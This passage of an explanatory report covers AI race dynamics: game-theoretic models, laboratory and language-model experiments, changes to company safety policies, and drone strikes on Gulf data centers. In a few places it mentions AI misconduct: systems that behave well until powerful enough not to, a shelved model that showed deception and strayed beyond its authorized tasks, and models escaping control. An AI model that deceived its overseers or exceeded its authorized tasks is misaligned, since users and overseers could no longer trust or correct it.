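The companies go too fast for two reasons. First, they are competing for the prize. A company that arrives a month earlier gains about 0.25 percent from being paid sooner and 2.5 percent from a better chance of winning, for a total of 2.75 percent. Second, each company considers the danger to its own stake but ignores the equal danger to its two rivals, so it counts only a third of the hazard it creates. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay cuts the total hazard by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

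Under a common rule, which binds all the companies at once, everyone arrives together. Speed no longer wins anyone the prize, and the rule takes account of the danger to all three. A cut of 0.25 percent is then enough to justify a month's delay. Gan also removes the two forces one at a time:

| | Hazard reduction needed to justify a month's delay | Compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
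|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, with both forces | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Danger to rivals only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The takeoff lasts 18 months under racing and 69 months under the common rule. Competing for the prize and ignoring part of the danger are worse together than either is alone, because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger will also take more risks to win.

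The contest's share of the blame therefore depends on which force one removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the possible improvement. If each company first counts all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then contributes only 39 percent of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe under racing is 25 percent instead of 75, the shares are 69 and 20 percent, with an average of 44 percent.

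The model's inputs are illustrative. The 75 percent risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, while surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put exactly half their compute into capability research. The model therefore shows how tempting the prize would have to be to explain that behavior, but it is not evidence that the prize is that tempting. The calibration also breaks down when the risk is below about 12 percent, as it is in the surveys. Companies would then put more than half their compute into capability research even without a prize, because they want their money sooner and ignore the danger to others.

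The common rule in the table is also extreme, because it cuts capability research almost to nothing for nearly six years. If the rule can delay the takeoff by no more than a year, the best version lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 47 percent. Most of the fall to 6 percent comes from the later years of waiting. All of these reductions depend on safety research being productive. If researchers learned nothing from the extra time, delay would only prolong the danger, and the companies would not choose it, nor would the common rule require it.

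### Restraint and extra safety work by racing companies

In Gan's model, one company slowing down alone reduces risk much less than a common rule. If one of the three slows to the common rule's pace, the other two reduce their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement the rule would bring. But if the prize is small relative to what each company has anyway, a little restraint by one can make the others speed up.

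In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the researchers found that competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to caution, and that this may leave all of them better off. The commitment must be convincing because a rival has no reason to slow down in response to a promise that the company could drop the next time it fell behind.

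Requiring more safety work helps, but racing companies undo part of the benefit. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the companies put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance is 4.1 percent. If safety research becomes a quarter more productive, the companies speed up, and the chance falls from 75 to 66 percent, rather than to the 63 percent it would reach at the old pace. In this model, audits such as those in the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 can therefore reduce risk, though they don't slow the race.

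Gan's common rule maximizes only what the companies have at stake, so it leaves out part of the public interest. People outside the industry would also lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to go even slower, but they would then wait longer for the benefits. As Amodei noted, no single law could bind both American and Chinese companies.

### The "suicide region"

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that, with enough competitors, companies keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained that they do so "because other firms are racing." A company that drops out would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

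*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) makes the same idea more precise by considering two states deciding when to deploy AGI. It is usually better to delay an expensive, irreversible investment that might go wrong, because the investor may learn something in the meantime. Tan argues that fear of coming second can eliminate the value of waiting, even if a disaster would hurt both sides equally.

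Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 10, and there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster that costs each state 200. A state that deploys first can expect 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 − 10 = −60. If its rival deploys first, it can expect −100. It would therefore rather go first, by a margin of 40, even though it expects to lose. The margin is the same if the disaster is ten times worse:

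| | Disaster costs each state 200 | Disaster costs each state 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −60 | −960 |
| Rival deploys first | −100 | −1,000 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows both include the expected cost of the disaster, so it cancels out when a state compares them. In the left-hand column, going first beats coming second whenever the prize is worth more than 20, but deploying is worth the risk to that state only if the prize is worth more than 220. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region." In the right-hand column, it runs from 20 to 2,020. The states there are no more eager to deploy than in the left-hand column, but they do so at an expected loss to themselves over a much wider range of prize values.

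A state that thinks its own AI is safer has a further reason to hurry. If it gives its own system a 60 percent chance of success and its rival's 50 percent, its margin in favor of going first rises from 40 to 70 when a disaster would mean a loss of 200, and to 250 when the loss would be 2,000. The people most worried about a catastrophe can therefore be the most eager to build AI first. They may be right that their rival's system is less safe. But if each side thinks its own is safer, at least one of them is mistaken, and both will rush.

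Tan's argument is weakest in the bottom row of the table, where Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the first state waits, so "nobody deploys" is never an option. Suppose instead that the rival will deploy with probability p. Waiting is then worth −100p in the left-hand column, so the first state should deploy only if p is above 60 percent. In the right-hand column, the threshold is 96 percent. The size of the disaster now matters again, and a worse disaster makes it easier to hold back. Tan acknowledges that a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found stable cooperation in a game where the players choose whether to start racing.

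The "suicide region" describes well what happens to states that have lost all hope of restraint by the other side, but it can't show that they ought to lose hope. The same limit applies to Tan's prediction that "warning shots" (serious but survivable AI disasters) will fail to slow the race. An accident could slow it by persuading each government that the other has become more cautious, even if the prize is just as tempting as before.

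### Where the models disagree

In all of these models, finishing first is better than finishing second, a disaster hurts people besides those who cause it, and each player neglects some or all of the harm to others. Under those conditions, careful people can end up with less safety than they all want. But the models have conflicting implications for several questions that matter for policy.

The models disagree about whether greater danger leads to more caution. In Tan's model, it doesn't change the decision to deploy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. When the danger is low, they race. When it is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by pausing briefly whatever its rival does. In between, the companies may race or hold back, depending on what each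 expects the other to do. The crucial difference is that a company in this model can pause and start again, while a state in Tan's model loses if it doesn't go first.

More competitors usually mean more danger. In Gan's model, where each new company brings its own compute, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues keep the industry's total resources fixed and still find that having more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. They also find that giving each company more resources makes AGI safer when there are few companies and more dangerous when there are many. Limiting compute could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few companies.

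Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would reduce both enmity and the number of racers. But a merged team would also be more powerful, and the models leave out the danger of one company or government controlling very powerful AI.

Openness is harder to judge because it can mean knowing how far a rival has progressed or having access to what the rival has discovered. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing a rival's position tends to make things worse. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. These results are compatible because each team in Armstrong's model chooses only once, so it can use the information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. If rivals can respond to each other over time, each can use the same information to hold back for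 as long as the other does. Tan expects monitoring to ease a race in its early stages, while both sides can see that nobody is close to AGI, but to intensify it sharply once one of them is close.

Gan shows that if every company published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger created by its research, so they would choose the same pace as under a common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some research private. What they publish also reaches foreign rivals, so a government with high enmity toward another country would object to the sharing that Gan's result requires.

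### Does safety have to cost speed?

The models' results depend most on the assumption that safety slows a developer down. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety directly from a team's score. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, safety and speed draw on the same budget, and in Tan's, safety improves only with time. Gan assumes that half of what safety researchers learn requires no extra compute, but they still need time to learn it.

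A small change to Armstrong's model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that full safety costs a team k points of its score instead of 1. To make up a lead of D, the follower now has to cut its safety by D/k, so the most safety that the leader can keep is

s = D/(ke)

With D = 0.2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 60 percent if k is 0.5, and to zero if k is 0.2. Halving how much safety work slows development helps exactly as much as halving enmity. Reducing this slowdown may be the more promising approach for two governments that distrust each other, since engineers can make safety tests faster even if relations don't improve. Gan's results suggest that developers would use some, but not all, of the improvement to go faster.

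For some kinds of safety, k may be negative. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion of Armstrong's model on the forum LessWrong, suggested that AI might have to be safe in some respects to be effective in the real world. A bank won't pay for an AI agent that deletes its records, and an army won't want a drone that attacks its own troops. Competition should encourage that kind of safety, as it encouraged reliable cars.

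Loss of control could come from AI systems that behave well until they are powerful enough not to. Customers couldn't tell such a system from a safe one by using it, so they wouldn't pay extra for the months of testing that might reveal the difference. The developer of the most reliable product on the market could still have a strong reason to skip those tests.

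## What experiments and company conduct show about racing and safety

Models such as Armstrong's and Gan's predict that developers accept more danger when they have rivals. The cleanest test would give some people a rival and others none, then compare the risks they took. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) summarizes earlier laboratory contests, which found that people often gamble more when the winner takes most of the prize or when they would probably lose otherwise, though the effect depends on the details. Few of those contests let players build up a lead over many rounds by taking risks, as developers might by cutting corners on safety, so Fernández Domingos and Han designed a game that does.

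### A race between two players

In one experiment, people recruited online played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points per round, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

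The danger came at the end. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. These are the average earnings in a nine-round race, which is the expected length:

| Maximum risk | Each player, if both are always Safe | Each player, if both are always Unsafe | A player who is Unsafe once, against a rival who never is |
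|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

In the two riskier groups, both players do much better if both stay Safe, but a single Unsafe move breaks the tie and wins the whole prize. At 10 percent, two players who choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who stay Safe, so choosing Unsafe there is hardly a mistake.

After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but the players weren't. The 10 percent group is harder to compare with the others because the researchers added it later and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two groups. When the researchers adjusted for such differences and for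 the pairing of players, the gap between the groups was no longer statistically clear.

Players' willingness to gamble didn't predict Unsafe play either. The researchers measured it before the race by having each player choose one of six coin flips, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, but the link was only borderline in the type of analysis the researchers had registered beforehand.

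The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. In the same simpler analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. Players who were behind chose it more often only when the researchers let the effect of position depend on what both players had just done, and that result was statistically significant in just one version.

The experiment suggests that people copy a rival's recklessness, and presumably their caution too. But every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition itself made anyone take more risks. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, while the models are about disasters that hurt everyone.

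A race could also be dangerous even if competition changed nobody's behavior, because it would tend to put the least careful developer in front. *Humans Are More Diverse*, a reanalysis of the data by Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), found that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. This gap is partly built into the rules, since Unsafe moves are faster, but any real race in which precautions take time would give less careful developers the same advantage.

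### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play the game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5 nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4 nano, and from 73 to 83 percent for three Gemini models.

The models also responded to danger in very different ways. The figures for models below cover whole races, and those for people start from the second round:

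| Share of Unsafe choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Claude Opus 5 was the most abrupt, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

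Each model was also much more uniform than the human players. When the researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 race fell into two. A sentence in the prompt could change a model's choices more than any feature of the game. Changing the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Human groups with different tastes for gambling all averaged between 49 and 62 percent Unsafe play.

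It's unclear how well the seven models understood the race. The researchers tested comprehension only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17 percent. A model with these results may choose Safe because of the word itself rather than the expected earnings.

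The results from Pham and colleagues give some reasons for caution about using models to advise companies or governments, though the study did not test them in that role. Ten officials would probably disagree about whether to match a rival's shortcut, but ten copies of one model would mostly agree, and a minister might mistake that agreement for confidence. An aide who described the government as bold in the prompt could also get a much riskier plan than one who asked about the same situation but described the government as careful. It would be sensible to ask several models, vary the description and see whether the advice changes. Most of the models in the study were small and cheap, so stronger ones may be steadier.

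The study also included races with three, four and five players, but only for two small OpenAI models. The rate of unsafe play was 16, 27 and 22 percent for GPT-5 nano, and 84, 87 and 84 percent for GPT-5.4 nano, so it did not rise steadily with the number of competitors. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that more competitors bring more danger, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompts.

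### Role-playing the race

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. Each turn, a team picks two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects, and can keep some of this secret. If a team builds AI that could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, a roll of the dice helps decide whether it is safe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

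No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many players knew about AI risk and discussed it at length. Teams playing companies often urged governments to take safety seriously while giving it low priority in their own research. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, someone usually cheated. Games that included an earlier pause, before anyone had reached the most advanced AI, often ended better.

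In the games, the companies generally behaved more recklessly than either government, especially near the end. That suggests commercial rivalry does more harm than rivalry between states, but most games took place in Europe or the United States, and players may have had little idea how a Chinese official would think. The two kinds of rivalry were also hard to separate, because the American companies usually sided with the American government and the Chinese companies with the Chinese government.

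There are many reasons not to treat these games as a forecast. Three of the four researchers helped design the game and ran it. They built it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and its rules assume that companies will race ahead unless governments act. The researchers had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many members work on AI risk. Players also know that the game is about to end. A team that waits on the last turn gives up its chance to win without protecting anyone, whereas a real chief executive who waits still has a future to look forward to.

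The games are more useful for finding plausible mistakes than for estimating how often people will make them. They show that people who are concerned about safety may still fail to hold back at the last moment, even when someone asks them directly whether to wait.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment and to check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

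Such a clause makes some sense for misuse. If a rival's model already helps anyone make a weapon, refusing to help prevents less harm than it otherwise would. The clause makes much less sense for loss of control. Suppose a rival's system and a second company's system each have an independent 10 percent chance of escaping control. The chance that at least one escapes is 19 percent. If the second company's precautions cut its own chance to 1 percent, the overall chance falls to about 11 percent. Those precautions reduce the overall risk by nearly as much as they would if the rival didn't exist.

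Anthropic made a firmer promise in 2023. It committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem." If one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

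Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to fit two years of AI progress into one:

- **It is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone.
- **Its rivals are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and wait if necessary.

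Neither promise applies if even one close competitor is careless, or merely secretive, because Anthropic then lacks the evidence. If five competitors each have an independent 80 percent chance of showing that they are careful, the chance that all five do so is only 33 percent. Anthropic's approach is a stricter version of what the players in the laboratory did, since they copied one rival and Anthropic has tied its caution to the worst of several.

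### What made Anthropic change its policy?

Rivalry between companies is the obvious explanation, and Anthropic's executives have offered it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one as telling TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

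In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) put more weight on other problems. The company had expected tests to show when a model became dangerous, but the results were often ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Some safeguards were also more than any single company could put in place. RAND, for instance, has judged that stopping the most capable states from stealing a model's weights is "currently not possible."

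Racing makes both problems harder to solve, though it causes neither. A company with no rivals could wait for the laboratory trial to finish before training its next model.

Rivalry between states plays a smaller and less direct part in Anthropic's account. The company complained that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had made little progress at the federal level. If fear of China helped cause that shift, it made a common rule less likely, and rivalry between American companies matters more without one.

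Outsiders can't easily test any of these reasons, because a company that simply wanted to sell more would also have dropped the pledge and blamed its competitors. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought The Wall Street Journal's account, which attributed the decision to competitive pressure, was oversimplified but not wrong. He also reported that many outsiders considered the decision a broken promise, and that some now trust no AI company's safety commitments.

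Anthropic had loosened its rules before. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections, it narrowed them so they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the dangers in question didn't depend on that kind of theft. That may be right, but the timing shows how easily a company can change a standard it wrote for itself. Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy between the February rewrite and the end of May 2026.

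### When caution pays

The same policy also provides some of the best evidence that competition can spread precautions. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's publication in 2023, and that some companies later added similar filters to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union then began to require leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic is praising its own work, but the laws exist, and they make it harder for a company to drop its framework, though they do less to stop it from weakening the framework.

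These precautions spread partly because they were affordable. Anthropic found that it could apply its ASL-3 protections at a reasonable cost even if other companies didn't do the same, but it doubts that any company could meet the higher standards alone. This fits the modified version of Armstrong's model, in which competitors give up much less safety when safety slows them down less.

OpenAI gave a stronger example of restraint in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements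 were slowing releases.

OpenAI held the model back despite strong rivals and a planned release date, which is evidence against the view that competition always wins. But it probably had a commercial reason to wait too, since customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also had its reputation to consider after the Hugging Face break-in that summer. The wait was short, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. And shelving a product doesn't necessarily slow the race toward more powerful AI, because a company can still use an unreleased model for research.

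A harder test would be a model that customers liked and only the company's own researchers distrusted. Holding it back would cost the company months of revenue, and few outsiders would ever know the company had a reason to.

### Chinese laboratories and governments

Racing alone doesn't seem to explain how careful companies are, because American and Chinese companies differ on one measure, the publication of safety evaluations. By Anthropic's count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any as of 2025. This fits the idea that a developer that is behind will cut corners to catch up, but it fits other explanations about as well. Chinese laboratories have less money, and a small team may not write up tests it has done. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require many providers to assess their services and file information with regulators, which gives them less reason to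 publish. Those assessments deal largely with forbidden content, so they don't replace tests of whether a system could escape control.

The count therefore shows that outsiders know little about safety at most Chinese laboratories. This matters because a company with a policy like Anthropic's needs evidence that its rivals are careful before it promises to wait for safety. A Chinese laboratory that tests its models thoroughly but keeps the results private gives such a company no more reason to make that promise than one that doesn't test at all.

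There is much less evidence about governments. Anthropic publishes old versions of its policy with the changes marked, so anyone can see where it has weakened its commitments. Armed forces rarely publish comparable documents, and a general who shortened an AI system's testing to keep up with a rival would have little reason to announce it.

Governments would not necessarily behave worse than companies. They have more to fear from losing, and no shared law binds the United States and China. But a government is responsible for everyone who lives in its country, while a company's owners can lose only their investment and their own share of the disaster. A government that took this responsibility seriously would take far more of the danger into account than Gan's companies do, if its officials believed the danger was real.

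## When AI runs on the rivals' own data centers

A government's caution also depends on whose computers AI runs on. Most of the world's advanced chips are in the United States, in China or in countries that host one of the two, and many of the companies that own those chips also sell to armed forces. Chips, data centers and networks can be described as combatant-owned infrastructure if they belong to states that may fight each other or serve those states' armed forces, though this is not an established term.

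The argument that such infrastructure turns an AI race into an arms race has four steps:

1. The same chips can serve a hospital or choose targets for an air force.
2. Outsiders can't tell which of these they are doing.
3. Each new cluster of chips therefore looks like military capacity.
4. The rival builds clusters of its own, restricts the supply of chips or prepares to strike.

The first two steps are the strongest. The Intercept (2026) reported that Google says the Pentagon uses its ordinary public cloud as well as separate networks, and that Google executives worried they couldn't tell how the Israeli military was using their services. Satellite photos of a data center's cooling equipment can help analysts estimate its power use, but they can't show what software is running. Even if analysts correctly identify what a data center is running, that information may soon be out of date, because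 cloud companies can move work from one building to another within hours.

The argument applies only to states that already fear each other, because its third step depends on that fear. Canada knows no more than China does about what runs in a new data center in Ohio, but it doesn't treat the data center as a threat.

### Attack, defense and telling them apart

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked when steps that make one state safer will frighten another. He found that it depends mainly on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether states can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defense. He proposed a rough test of the advantage: does a state have to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack? The two conditions give four possible worlds:

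| | States can't tell attack from defense | States can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | The most dangerous world: even a state that wants only safety has to prepare to attack | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but an aggressor may still win |
| **Defense has the advantage** | States alarm each other, but all can be fairly safe at once | The safest world |

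AI seems to do poorly on the second condition. A system that finds software flaws can help a bank repair its network or an intelligence agency break into someone else's, and its work is the same until someone decides how to use the results. Data centers add to the doubt because outsiders don't know whether a cluster has any military use, let alone whether that use is defensive.

It is harder to say whether AI favors attack. It could help defenders fix software faster than attackers can exploit it, and better sensors could make surprise invasions harder. But data centers are easy to attack because they are large, can't move, and depend on cooling units and generators that stand in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that an attacker could shut down a whole site by disabling part of its cooling (quoted in Kahn 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE,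 Bahrain*). A drone that costs tens of thousands of dollars can damage a site worth billions, so defense does badly on Jervis's dollar test.

This fragility matters most if an army comes to depend on a few large sites. Each side might then do much better by striking first, and each would know that the other had the same reason to hurry. An army that can switch to backup sites has less to fear from a first strike, so it has less reason to rush into one itself.

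### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, described this kind of spiral with a pair of equations between the world wars. If x and y are the two sides' levels of armament, then

rate of change of x = ky − ax + g

rate of change of y = kx − ay + g

Each side builds faster when the other has more (k), slows down as its own forces become expensive (a), and has a constant push to build (g) that doesn't depend on how much the other has. Richardson thought of g as grievance or ambition. For data centers, it would also include demand from ordinary customers.

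If the two sides are equal, the build-up stops where ax = kx + g, which gives x = g/(a − k). Take a = 1 and g = 10, start both sides at zero, and let them adjust once a year:

| k | After 3 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Stable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 65 | 88 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 200 | none |
| 1.1 | 33 | 159 | 573 | none |

When k is near 1, a small change in it has little effect at first but an enormous effect in the end. After three years, a contest that will level off looks almost the same as one that never will, so there is good reason to doubt anyone who is sure which kind the AI build-up is.

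Jervis's second condition affects what each side reacts to. Suppose k is 0.9 and only 1 of each side's 10 points of push comes from the armed forces, while the other 9 come from banks, hospitals and chatbot users. If neither side can tell military computing from civilian, each reacts to all of the other's computing and both end up at 100. If both can, each reacts only to the other's military computing, which settles at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Adding 9 for civilian use gives 19, so about four fifths of the build-up in the first case comes from being unable to tell the two apart.

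One side can also stop the spiral alone. If A reacts at a rate of 1.5 and B at only 0.5, A settles at 100 and B at 60. When a = 1 for both, the build-up levels off as long as the product of the two reaction rates is below 1. But B would have to accept being well behind, which a government with a high r would find hard.

Richardson's equations have a mixed record. He found that the combined military spending of the two European alliances from 1909 to 1913 rose almost exactly as his equations predicted. But five years of budgets give only four year-to-year changes, and many other accelerating curves would have fit them too. Later studies of India and Pakistan found some of the expected pattern, while results for Greece and Turkey depend on the years and methods used. American and Soviet military budgets often followed each country's own previous budget more closely than the rival's. Bureaucracies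 tend to base each budget on the last one, and governments react to what they think a rival has, which can be mistaken. During the missile gap, American estimates of Soviet missiles were badly wrong.

Richardson said his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think." They help show what would make a spiral better or worse, but nobody has measured k for AI. Most spending on American data centers follows expected revenue, which belongs in g, and there is little public evidence that Chinese officials order a new cluster when an American company builds one. So far, the clearer reactions have been restrictions and missile attacks in the Persian Gulf.

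### The Gulf data centers

Before 2026, wartime attacks on data centers were mostly hacks. In 2024, for example, Ukrainian hackers destroyed data at a Russian center with military ties (Asia Times, 2026). That changed soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026.

Before sunrise on March 1, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it too. It isn't clear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahrain site. Fire, power failures and water used to fight the fires added to the damage. Banks, payment companies and the delivery and taxi app Careem lost service. Amazon waived its March charges for customers in the affected regions, at an estimated cost of $150 million, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers*.

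Cloud companies keep groups of data centers apart so that one accident can't disable them all. This separation works well against floods and cut cables, but Bahrain lost a second group in April and its whole cloud region went offline. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that Amazon gave up in September on recovering data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE's three groups. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

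Iran's Revolutionary Guard told state media that it had attacked "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. This is an odd reason, because bombing a data center reveals little about what it is used for. On March 11, the Tasnim news agency published a list of about 30 more sites belonging to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Nobody has shown publicly that any military work ran in the buildings Iran hit. In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt point out that American rules generally require cloud contractors to keep military data inside the United States or on American bases, unless an official grants an exception. An army might still want AI to run near the fighting, because distance slows the answers, but that is a guess about what would be useful.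 Amazon declined to comment.

*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense institute RUSI, considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew either. It suggests that Iran may also have wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, hurt American technology shares and make ordinary people feel the war. If so, Iran would have had reason to hit Amazon even if no army had ever rented its servers. The attacks therefore support the second step of the argument better than the third, because Iran couldn't tell what the data centers were for but may not have cared very much.

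Both sides continued to attack data centers. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran on March 5. The digital rights group SMEX notes that one reportedly had links to the Revolutionary Guard. About a month after the first strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai.

On July 21, Iran attacked Amazon's site in Bahrain again. Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), from Russian state media, reported that the Revolutionary Guard called this a reply to American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant. The Guard also described the data center as the "digital eye" of US Central Command, according to The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026). Only the second reason depends on the data center having a military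 use. Amazon's cloud region there had been out of service since April, so the strike probably did little to disrupt American operations.

Goldman's CNN article *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reported that satellite images showed extensive damage, and that the United States had also attacked an Iranian data center. By late November, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, was threatening American-owned data centers across the region if the war resumed. CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes* reported that he predicted an economic crisis worse than that of 1929. His prediction is far-fetched, but he was threatening the economy rather than an air force.

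The UAE has changed its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, one of the largest projects outside the United States. Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari of Reuters (2026) report in *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* that officials now expect to spread the campus across the country and are considering air defenses and underground buildings. These are sensible defensive steps, but they would also make a commercial AI project look much more like a military base.

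### When a data center is a lawful target

Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker may aim only at military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it would give the attacker a definite advantage at the time. This definition is in a 1977 treaty that Iran, Israel and the United States haven't joined, but it binds them as customary law.

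For data centers, what matters is what a particular building is doing or will do, not who owns it. Klonowska and Schmitt's analysis leads to these results:

| The data center | Is it a military objective? |
|---|---|
| Runs AI that an army is using to plan strikes | Yes |
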